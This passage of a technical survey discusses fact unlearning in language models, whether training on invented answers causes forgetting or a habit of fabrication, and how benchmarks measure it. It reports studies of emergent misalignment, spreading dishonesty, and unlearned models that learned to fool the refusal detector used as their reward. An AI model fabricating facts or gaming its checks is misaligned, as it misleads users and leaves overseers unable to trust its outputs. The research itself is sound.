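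In one version of the experiment, every training fact was new to the model. When the researchers stopped training early, the model still got 95.6% of the most securely known test facts right. When they continued until it had learned the whole training set, this fell to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on facts it already knew well scored 98.4%.

The damage also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. A simple equation accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy on these new kinds of question:

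$$\text{accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,k - 3.0\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If unknown facts make up half the training set, learning them all lowers the score on new kinds of question by about 1.5 points. The corresponding drop on the kinds of question in the training set was about 4 points.

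Gekhman and colleagues thought the spread to new kinds of question supported the idea that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. But they note that a model may answer wrongly either because it has forgotten the fact or because it hallucinates despite still knowing it. Their experiment counts both as hallucination.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later tried to separate the causes. They taught a small Qwen model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions give the model the same practice in answering without prior knowledge and require it to store the same number of facts. If the damage comes from a habit of answering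 without knowledge, or from running out of room for old facts, it should be the same in both.

They also tried two intermediate kinds of name, replacing one or two parts of a realistic name with fragments of random identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting increased with the similarity between the new names and the names of real cities inside the untrained model:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
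|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After training on a million new facts, the model's score fell by 39 points when the facts used realistic names, but by at most 4 when they used random identifiers. Neither a learned tendency to answer nor limited capacity would produce this difference.

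Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model's factual memory as a table that stores each answer under an internal vector for its subject. Write $k_x$ for the vector of subject $x$ and $u_y$ for the vector of answer $y$. A training step that teaches the model answer $a$ for subject $x$ changes the score of answer $y$ for a different subject $x'$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_x \cdot k_{x'}\big),$$

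where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. If a developer teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly.

The model gets a known fact wrong when a competing answer overtakes the correct one. This is more likely if the correct answer had only a small lead, and as the model learns more new facts, since their disturbances accumulate. On this account, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many with the same overlap would disturb an old fact about ten times as much.

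By the same reasoning, training the model to give London as King's birthplace should also raise London's score for other American novelists. The harm should be greater for novelists whose birthplaces the model had learned less firmly. This fits the damage to neighbouring subjects in RWKU, but it doesn't obviously explain the result on TriviaQA, where Llama 3 lost an even larger share of its score although the questions have little to do with the target. One possible reason is that the model had learned its TriviaQA answers less firmly to begin with.

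The interference explanation is more specific than the common idea that models forget because fine-tuning changes their parameters too much. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised moving the parameters away from earlier values, forgetting stayed near 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to hinder learning new facts. The size of the change also seems a poor explanation for why training on refusals and training on invented answers do different amounts of collateral damage. If Mekala and colleagues are right that refusals require more drastic changes than plausible falsehoods, refusal DPO should do more damage than counterfactual DPO, but it did less in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Neither group reports how far the parameters moved.

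The model may also retain the facts but become less able to use them. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a Qwen model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of known and new ones. When all the fine-tuning facts about one attribute were new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for other people fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on questions about real subjects.

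The model's attention to the person's name had weakened, so the name had less influence on the answer. When the researchers added a few known facts near the end of training, attention to names recovered and the model made far fewer errors. The test facts were not among those added, so much of that knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

Dang and colleagues also found that a small amount of new material did much more harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same type. RWKU's pairs are an extreme case because they never reward a true biography. However, Dang and colleagues used made-up people, whose details contradicted nothing the model had learned, whereas the false biographies of King contradict facts it has already learned.

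### A habit of inventing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide the clearest case of a learned habit. They argue that when a model can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best single guess for all of them is

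$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With the ordinary next-word loss, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct options for familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those for unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each. On TriviaQA, they trained a model to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model used the phrase about equally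 often whether or not it knew the answer.

This mechanism could make a model trained on false biographies more willing to make up details about obscure people. It wouldn't explain errors about people the model knows well, because Kang and colleagues' models still got most familiar questions right. RWKU's neighbour questions are familiar ones, so the mechanism can account for little of the damage there. King is also familiar to the model when unlearning starts, so unlearning trains it to give a false answer in place of one it knows, which Kang and colleagues did not study.

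In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model then gave answers to new questions that were about as wrong as those it was trained on. But when it had to choose between options for those questions, it still gave the true answer more probability than the false one, so it had evidently not lost the facts. Its MMLU score changed little, apart from a modest drop after some of the trivia training.

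This is better evidence of a habit than the RWKU results, because it compares free-form and multiple-choice answers to the same questions. But the model had been trained on false answers to well over a thousand questions in each domain. A model may need that variety, which RWKU's pairs lack, before it learns to answer falsely in general.

The training also affected behaviour unrelated to trivia or arithmetic. After mathematics training, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions ranged from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user and the model began to give malicious answers on other subjects.

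In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) obtained the same effect from incorrect advice. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers in any of these areas made the model misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When they rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, many of the resulting models were also misaligned. The effect therefore doesn't depend on next-word training, which makes it more plausible that a preference loss such as DPO could cause something similar.

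They also found that this kind of change is easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. So little training on a different subject could hardly restore a large body of lost knowledge. If counterfactual DPO causes damage through a similar habit, a little training on true answers on any subject should undo much of it.

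But misalignment is a different problem from factual error. Wang and colleagues identified internal features that control the misbehaviour and increased them one at a time. Increasing a "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Increasing a feature for sarcasm and satire led to more factual errors. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features for sarcasm and deception in four open models. A model could therefore become less accurate without becoming malicious, so research on malicious answers is only indirect evidence about fabrication.

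The apparent purpose of the training data also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. RWKU's training pairs give no sign that the false biographies are fiction. If the same principle holds for facts, this makes the damage more likely to spread.

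Dishonesty can also spread without any loss of ability. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a training set with 1% misaligned examples lowered the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25% and that of a similar Llama model by 8%. Neither model did worse on ordinary tasks.

### Persona vectors and single false facts

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal features that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for hallucination, researchers average the features over responses that fabricate and subtract the average over responses that don't:

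$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{fabricates}} - \bar{h}_{\text{does not}}.$$

Researchers can then project a model's features onto $v$ before and after training to see whether the model has moved towards the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2025 and, according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, found that movement along a vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait.

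Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used eight such vectors. After training on false answers, their models moved furthest towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. These traits are more consistent with a model that states things it doesn't believe than with one that has lost its knowledge and is guessing.

Their second experiment is closer to unlearning, because each model learned only one false fact. For each of 12 recent events within the model's knowledge, they used two sets of training examples to teach a false outcome. Answers in the first set just asserted the outcome, while answers in the second described a world where it was true, together with its consequences. To measure how strongly the model represented a statement as true, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal features.

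All the models stated the false outcome, but the probe still favoured the true outcome more strongly in some models than in others. The more strongly it favoured the true outcome, the more misaligned the model was on unrelated questions. For the plain assertions, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent story caused less misalignment than the plain assertions for 11 of the 12 facts.

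This gives a different reason to care about consistency. Training on contradictory biographies may leave the model saying false things about King while it still represents the truth, whereas training on a consistent one may change what it represents as true. If so, Ye and colleagues' consistent passages should cause a weaker habit of saying false things than their unconstrained ones. Comparing the two on HaluEval could have tested this. Counterfactual DPO complicates the prediction because it also suppresses the true text. If that weakens the model's representation of the truth, DPO should cause a weaker habit than plain fine-tuning on the same inventions. Ye and colleagues' HaluEval scores agree with this on Llama 3 but contradict it on Mistral.

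The persona vectors detected that the data were false but did not predict how far the effect would spread. Both sets of false statements scored higher on hallucination than matching true ones. The two sets had similar scores, although plain assertions led to more misalignment.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to unlearning. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) targets a persona direction for removal but doesn't test whether models hallucinate more afterwards. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training a model to stop refusing requests on one narrow topic made it misaligned in other areas. The misalignment was worse in areas that the model represented similarly to the target topic, and a retain loss largely repaired it. These results may not apply to unlearning facts about a person, because refusal is a behaviour. The link with similarity also suggests that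 habits and interference may not be entirely separate, since a habit learned on one subject may spread through the same overlaps in the model's representations that disturb facts.

### Telling lost knowledge from a habit

If a model says after unlearning that Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula*, it may have forgotten that she wrote *Frankenstein*, or it may have learned to make up answers. In the second case, it may still be able to pick *Frankenstein* from a list of books.

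An experiment could separate the two by testing the model before and after unlearning on facts that it originally knew, and on people who don't exist. The known facts would appear both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions. The results might look like this, with made-up percentages:

| Test | Starting model | If it lost knowledge | If it learned to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts, open questions: correct | 95 | 60 | 60 |
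| Same facts, multiple choice: correct | 97 | 70 | 95 |
| People who don't exist: declines to answer | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The last row, on people who don't exist, matters most. A high multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a model's memory is intact, because a weakened memory might still be good enough to recognise the right option. A model has no knowledge of invented people to forget, so if it abstains less often on questions about them, the way it responds must have changed. This test only works if the starting model declines such questions fairly often. Zephyr-7B expressed uncertainty on fewer than 2% of Gu and colleagues' open questions, so it would have almost no room to get worse.

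The experiment would also need a control for learning new statements of any kind. One group of models could learn true biographies of an obscure person, matched in length and format to the false biographies of King. If the true biographies did as much damage as the false ones, falsehood would not be the cause. A second group could undergo NPO until it had forgotten King to the same degree as the models trained on the false biographies, to show how much damage comes from suppressing the true text.

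Until someone runs such a test, interference is the best-supported explanation for the damage to neighbouring subjects. Kaplan and colleagues separated it from a habit of inventing in a controlled experiment, and it predicts damage to the model's knowledge of people similar to the target. It can also explain why invented answers do more damage than refusals, since a refusal gives the model no new facts to store. A habit of inventing is a plausible additional cause, and it would explain the rise in hallucination on subjects unrelated to the target better than interference does. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results show that training on falsehoods can produce such a habit while the model retains the facts, but they used supervised LoRA and did not test DPO. It is also still unknown whether biographies of a single person are enough to teach a model to invent.

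## How the side effects are detected

Suppose someone asks three unlearned models what the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's fictitious authors, does for a living. One correctly answers that he is a civil engineer, another answers "I don't know", and the third answers that he is a florist. Only the florist answer is a fabrication, but the usual forgetting scores don't reliably separate it from the refusal.

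RWKU uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of words in the correct answer (the reference) that also appear in the reply in the same order. Its references are short, such as "Portland". If the reference here is "civil engineer", the correct reply scores 1, while "I don't know" and "a florist" both score 0. A low score on the target means that the model did not produce the true answer, but does not show what it said instead.

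Full-sentence references, which TOFU uses, cause a different problem because a fabricated answer gets credit for the words it shares with the reference. If the reference is "Her father is a civil engineer", the reply "Her father is a florist" matches four of the reference's six words in order and scores 0.67. This makes the fabrication look like partial recall of the fact, while the refusal still scores 0.

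TOFU's forget quality doesn't use the reply at all. For each question $q$, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of the correct answer $c$ with the probabilities of $K$ wrong answers $w_k$ that they prepared in advance:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k \mid q)^{1/|w_k|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}.$$

The exponents correct for the answers' lengths, $|c|$ and $|w_k|$, by converting each probability into a typical probability per token. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.17, and the model apparently still retains the fact. If unlearning lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.1 as well, the ratio rises to 1. The test then compares these ratios with the retrained model's. The prepared wrong answers may not include "florist", so a model can fabricate a fluent answer and still pass.

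The test is also easier to pass when the forget set is small. It measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of $R$. To bring the p-value below 0.05, that gap must be about 0.10 with 400 questions (20 authors) and about 0.30 with 40 questions (two authors). In Mekala and colleagues' results, the starting model, which had unlearned nothing, had a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ on the larger set and 0.00019 on the smaller one. Gradient ascent failed clearly on the larger set but passed on the smaller one with a p-value of 0.24.

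Forget Utility, Mekala and colleagues' name for the marks from their GPT-4o mini judge, does depend on the reply. But the judge accepts coherent refusals and doesn't check whether other answers are true. The three replies would therefore get these marks:

| Reply | ROUGE-L recall (reference "civil engineer") | Forget quality | Forget Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A civil engineer" | 1 | Ignores the reply | 1 |
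| "I don't know" | 0 | Ignores the reply | 1 |
| "A florist" | 0 | Ignores the reply | 1 |

The refusal and the fabrication get the same score. Retain Cost can't distinguish them either, because it is a ratio of falls in ROUGE scores. RWKU's fluency score measures only how varied a model's word sequences are, so it doesn't detect fabrication. Counterfactual DPO with full fine-tuning had the highest fluency score of any method that Jin and colleagues tested on Llama 3.

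### What the general tests ask a model to do

Jin and colleagues used the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, in which each question has one true answer and several false ones. Their prompt contains six worked examples and the question but does not list the possible answers. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to produce each answer, and marks the question correct if the true answer is the most likely.

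The model writes no text in this TruthfulQA test, so it can neither abstain nor fabricate. The questions also cover only popular misconceptions. A model that invents birthplaces for obscure poets may still reject the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because its training data contained that claim and corrections of it many times. A stable TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not begun to fabricate.

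Ye and colleagues used a different version, MC2, which can include several true answers and measures their combined share of the probability. Suppose a model gives one true answer a probability of 0.3, two other true answers 0.2 and 0.1, and a false answer 0.4. The model gets no credit on MC1 if the options are the first true answer and the false one, because the false answer is more likely. On MC2 it scores 0.6, the sum of the three true answers' probabilities. Ye and colleagues' scores of about 0.51 for Llama 3 therefore can't be compared with the 36.8 that Jin and colleagues measured before unlearning.

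Researchers have criticised TruthfulQA on two grounds. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a few simple rules could pick the true option for almost 80% of the multiple-choice questions from the options alone, because the true one often stands out. The benchmark's creators then released a version with two options per question. This flaw matters less for RWKU, where the evaluator scores each option separately and the model can't compare them. Richard Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that TruthfulQA scores largely follow a model's general capability, so a lower score may mean that the model has become less capable rather than less truthful.

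TriviaQA does require a written answer. Jin and colleagues score it with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference is "Mary Shelley". The reply "Mary Shelley" scores 1, while "I don't know" and "Bram Stoker" both score 0. "That would be novelist Mary Shelley" has perfect recall, but only two of its six words are in the reference, so it scores 0.5. "Mary Wollstonecraft", the name of Shelley's mother, also scores 0.5. A correct but wordy answer can therefore get the same score as a false one.

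Wordiness may explain part of the TriviaQA loss after counterfactual DPO. The method trains a model to prefer long biographies, and the added detail would lose marks even when its answers contain the right facts. Wordiness can't explain the sharp fall in scores on neighbouring subjects, because those scores measure recall, which doesn't penalise extra words. Jin and colleagues could measure the effect of wordiness by scoring the same TriviaQA replies for recall alone.

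### HaluEval and the score of 0.335

Li, Cheng and colleagues built *HaluEval* to test how well models recognise hallucinations. It contains ChatGPT replies that people labelled and hallucinated answers that the team generated with ChatGPT. The model usually reads a question and an answer, then replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer contains a hallucination. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, uses this format and reports the share of "Yes" replies alongside accuracy.

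A model may spot an error in ChatGPT's answer and still make up an answer of its own. If Ye and colleagues used HaluEval to test whether models recognise such errors, the scores would be only indirect evidence of fabrication.

They don't give the prompt or the scoring rule, so it is unclear what their "non-hallucination rate" measures. This matters most for their lowest score, 0.335 for Mistral after counterfactual DPO. If the score is accuracy on yes-or-no questions, it looks worse than chance, but what counts as chance depends on how many of the answers contain hallucinations. In the human-labelled part, which best fits Ye and colleagues' description, the share is about a fifth. A model that could not recognise hallucinations at all would get these scores:

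| How the model answers | Half of the answers hallucinated | A fifth of the answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 50% | 80% |
| Always "Yes" | 50% | 20% |
| "Yes" to three-quarters, at random | 50% | 35% |

On the human-labelled part, a bias towards "Yes" could produce a score close to 0.335, in which case the low score would not show that Mistral had begun to fabricate. On an evenly split set, a bias alone can't push accuracy below 50%. To score lower, the model would have to judge many answers the wrong way round, or give replies that are neither "Yes" nor "No" and that the scorer counts as wrong. Both are possible after training on long biographies.

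Other scores are mixed evidence for the yes-or-no format. Mistral's starting score of 0.819 fits it, because it is close to the 80% that a model would get by always saying "No". But refusal DPO raised Llama 3's score to 0.918, and Ye and colleagues suspect that over-refusal helped. Refusing to judge answers would not help much in a yes-or-no test, because a strict scorer would give refusals no credit, and one that counted every reply other than "Yes" as "No" would give a model that always refused about 80%.

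The score of 0.918 makes more sense if the models wrote their own answers and Ye and colleagues counted those without a hallucination, because every refusal would then count as a success. There would be no chance level, and 0.335 would mean that about two-thirds of Mistral's replies contained hallucinations. Counterfactual DPO ranks below NPO and refusal DPO on either reading, but the ranking is direct evidence about fabrication only if the models wrote their own answers. Publishing the replies, or the share of "Yes" answers, would show which reading is correct.

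### How much of a difference could be chance

For each target, Jin and colleagues tested the model on 50 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from TriviaQA. They fixed the random seed and reported no error bars. If a model answers a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ randomly chosen ones is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Llama 3's starting score on TruthfulQA is 0.368. Using that as $p$, with 50 questions, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points. A 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, so a single target's score could be 13 points too high or too low. For TriviaQA, with 100 questions and a starting score of 53.5, the standard error is at most about 5 points.

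The published scores are much more precise than this because they average 100 targets. The TruthfulQA questions seem to differ between targets. If the starting model had been tested on the same 50 questions each time, its score would be a multiple of 2, and 36.8 is not. With 100 independent samples, the standard error would fall from 6.8 points to 0.7, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the samples must overlap a great deal. If those 817 are treated as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, the standard error can't be much below 1.7 points, however many samples are drawn.

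Comparing the same questions before and after unlearning reduces the error further, because questions that were unusually hard or easy affect both scores. Suppose the model loses $b$ correct answers out of $n$ and gains $c$. The score falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 18 of 50 questions right before unlearning and 15 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points. If the two scores came from different questions, the standard error of the fall would be 9.4 points. If they came from the same questions, the standard error would be 4.4 points if the model lost four correct answers and gained one, and 8.2 points if it lost ten and gained seven. Using the same questions therefore reduces the standard error most when unlearning changes few answers.

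Even in the favourable case, one target is not enough to establish a fall of 6 points. The average fall of 5.3 points on TruthfulQA after counterfactual DPO is more convincing. Even if about a third of the answers changed, as in the unfavourable case, and the 100 targets together gave no more information than one pass through the 817 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The fall of 27.7 points on TriviaQA would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions even if it came from a single target.

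These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. A method might do more damage with another seed or another set of invented biographies, and testing one trained model on more questions can't reveal that. Averaging over 100 separately trained models accounts for some of this variation. Ye and colleagues, who also used one seed, don't report how much their scores varied between targets.

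### Is "I don't know" genuine?

Gu and colleagues developed several tests of whether an unlearned model admits what it doesn't know. The simplest is the rejection rate, the share of open-ended questions about the forgotten subject that the model declines or answers with uncertainty. They used about 1,200 questions on hazardous biology and detected refusals by searching the responses for words and phrases such as "unclear" and "I don't know".

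The search can mistake a fabrication for a refusal, for example when a made-up sentence says that a virus was "unknown" before 1952. Gu and colleagues checked the search against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements of 4,000 replies. It found 90.6% of the refusals but also flagged 2.3% of the other replies. That false-alarm rate is higher than some of the rates they measured, such as 1.85% before unlearning and 1.36% after RMU, so those could be mostly false alarms.

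To measure whether refusals last, Gu and colleagues follow each one with the question "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and tell the model to answer yes or no. They then calculate

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{questions the model declines both times}}{\text{questions it declines the first time}}.$$

"Yes" counts as declining again. Stability was 41% for the model that had undergone RMU and then refusal training, and 14% for the model that had undergone RMU alone, though the 14% is based on only about 16 initial refusals.

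The follow-up question is not ideal. "No" could mean that the model isn't sure, or it could mean "No, I don't know the answer", but Gu and colleagues count both as abandoning the refusal. A model that says "Yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Asking the original question again in different words would avoid both problems.

Another test, for multiple-choice questions, adds "I don't know" as option E and records how often the model chooses it. The test is then repeated with the text of option E replaced by an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that chose E because it lacked the answer should stop choosing E.

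Models unlearned with NPO and other methods based on gradient ascent chose E very often in both versions. Their first word gave the reason, because these models put nearly all the probability on a few tokens and had learned to avoid A to D, where the true answers had been. When Gu and colleagues moved the extra option to a random position, the preference vanished:

| Method, with shuffled positions | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
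|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| Random choice among five options | 20% | 20% |

With about 1,200 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so NPO's two rates are too close to show a preference for "I don't know". A researcher who used only the fixed position would have concluded that NPO made the model admit ignorance.

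Gu and colleagues also varied the layout, for instance by labelling the options with lower-case letters or the names of Greek letters. The share of questions on which the starting model chose "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 1.12 points across layouts. After RMU this rose to 12.13 points, so testing a single layout could give a misleading result.

The measures of honesty on retained subjects can also miss fabrication. One is the agreement rate, which is how often the model says yes when asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable. This measures consistency, so a model that invents answers and then calls them reasonable would score well. Another is how far the model's accuracy drops when it is given worked examples in which the correct option is always A. This shows how easily a bad pattern misleads the model, which may have little to do with how often it fabricates.

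### Similar RWKU scores from different behaviour

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) examined the text models generate when their RWKU scores improve. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to forget ten people one at a time, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question, scores them with a reward, and makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

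The comparison covered four rewards. The first rewarded answers that contained no words from a list associated with the target. The second used the same list and added a bonus for not refusing. The third used a language model as a judge and favoured useful answers about the broader topic, such as martial arts in general when the target was Bruce Lee. The fourth rewarded refusals.

After unlearning, the model answered 60 questions about each target, none of them used in training. A separate language model then checked each reply for six properties: naming the target, revealing information about it, answering the question, giving useful information about the broader topic, refusing or avoiding the question, and switching language.

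All four rewards lowered the RWKU score on the target. These are the median results for three of them on the 3-billion-parameter model, after a short period of ordinary training on broad-topic answers:

| Reward | Change in RWKU target score | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals target information | Refuses or avoids | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed words | −0.316 | 60% | 33% | 73% | 0.193 |
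| No listed words, bonus for not refusing | −0.217 | 95% | 45% | 33% | 0.153 |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 7% | 0% | 100% | 0.238 |

The last two rewards lowered the target score by similar amounts, and their results for individual people overlapped. But one of the resulting models usually gave a substantial answer and revealed information about the target almost half the time, while the other refused nearly everything. A developer could not tell from the RWKU score which model they had. For some people, the score hardly changed even though the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

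The model trained with the reward for broad-topic answers gave useful information 98% of the time and revealed target information 2% of the time. The checker also marked 83% of its replies as refusing or avoiding the question. These figures are compatible because a reply about martial arts in general, rather than the target, is both useful and evasive. But the refusal column is hard to interpret because it combines refusing with changing the subject, and separate labels would have been clearer.

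None of the six labels records whether a reply is true. During training, the judge gave full marks to a reply that named *The Last Samurai*, a film about sword-fighting soldiers, as an example of karate in the cinema. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the reply contains questionable details. A model could fill its broad-topic answers with such errors and still do well on their check. They also did not test counterfactual DPO, so their results are better evidence about RWKU's scores than about fabrication.

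Their models also learned to fool the automatic refusal detector that two of the rewards relied on most directly. One model, rewarded for not refusing, answered a question about Marx with paragraphs about the rules it had to follow as an AI, and the detector did not class this as a refusal. Another, rewarded for refusing, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the detector classed as a refusal. An evaluation therefore needs a different detector from the one used in training, and people should read some of the replies.

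### A protocol for measuring fabrication

A better test would classify what the model says about each question before and after unlearning. It would use open questions with short, checkable answers about the target, neighbouring subjects and unrelated subjects. The researchers would give every reply one label:

- **Correct:** it gives the true answer, whatever the wording or length.
- **Abstained:** it says that it doesn't know or declines, and offers no specific answer.
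- **Fabricated:** it gives a specific false answer, even if it sounds unsure.

Under these rules, answering a question about King's birthplace with "I'm not certain, but probably London" counts as a fabrication. Gibberish and replies that change the subject need a separate category, because NPO produces many of them and they would otherwise inflate one of the three counts. The person or model assigning the labels should have the reference answer but should not be told which method produced the reply.

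The main test compares counterfactual DPO with two controls, refusal DPO and NPO. Refusal DPO differs from counterfactual DPO only in the preferred answer, while NPO only suppresses the true text. Researchers would save copies of each model during training and compare copies that answer the same share of target questions correctly, for example 40%. Otherwise a method might look safer only because it had forgotten less.

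Matching the models on one target is imprecise because RWKU has only about 66 questions per target, including the attacks. With that many questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of 6 points. Researchers should match the methods on averages over many targets, and use one set of target questions to choose the copies and another to report the results. They should also repeat the training with several seeds.

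Several hundred questions on unrelated subjects would be enough to detect a moderate change in how often the model fabricates. For example, if unlearning changed whether the reply was a fabrication on a fifth of the questions and raised the overall fabrication rate by 5 percentage points, a paired test would need about 620 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in one trained model.

The labels can separate outcomes that an accuracy score would combine. Suppose the starting model and three unlearned models answer 400 unrelated questions, with these made-up results:

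| Model | Correct | Abstained | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of replies that aren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 240 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| Has lost knowledge only | 160 | 60 | 180 | 75% |
| Has learned to invent | 160 | 20 | 220 | 92% |
| Over-refuses | 160 | 140 | 100 | 42% |

All three unlearned models have 40% accuracy. The model that has only lost knowledge fabricates 60 more answers than before, because it lacks the answer to more questions and still guesses at the same rate when it does. An increase in fabrications therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a habit of fabricating. The last column is better evidence of such a habit.

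The 40 questions that the starting model declined to answer are especially useful because they can reveal a habit of making things up, which lost knowledge would not explain. Researchers could add questions about people who don't exist for the same purpose. A persona vector might give an early warning during training, but researchers would still need to check it against the model's replies.

Abstentions need a further check, since training can make a model say "I don't know" without any loss of knowledge. Researchers could ask each declined question again in different words, then as a multiple-choice question with "I don't know" in a random position and an irrelevant sentence as a control. They should also sample several replies to each question, because a model that usually abstains might still invent an answer one time in five. Balbastre and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely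 reply, and they warn that a fact missing from that reply may still appear under random sampling.

Suppose that all three methods produce the same amount of forgetting, but counterfactual DPO turns 25 of the 40 declined answers into fabrications, while NPO turns 6 and refusal DPO turns 2. If similar gaps appeared across targets and seeds, the invented training answers would be the most likely cause. If NPO's figure were also close to 25, suppressing the true text would be enough to explain the effect.

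## Changes to the method that reduce fabrication

Nobody has yet tested the proposed remedies this way. Researchers have reported forgetting scores, refusal rates and general accuracy, mostly on different models, but few have counted false answers about the target. Some methods keep the invented answers and try to limit the harm, while others train the model to refuse or train it without a preferred answer.

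### Keeping the invented answers

AltPO adds a retain loss to counterfactual DPO. For each question in the forget set, training also draws a random question from the retain set and rewards its correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_a, y_f \mid x_f)\big] - w \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_r).$$

Here $y_a$ is an invented answer to the forget question $x_f$, and $y_f$ is the true answer. $y_r$ is the correct answer to the retained question $x_r$, and $w$ weights the retain loss.

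With this loss, Mekala and colleagues kept model utility on TOFU at 0.62, the same as before unlearning. The score covers real authors and general facts as well as the retained fictitious authors, so accuracy held up on subjects outside the retain set. But model utility measures only how well the model knows the right answers, so it would not reveal whether the model had begun to invent answers where it used to say "I don't know", since neither reply is right.

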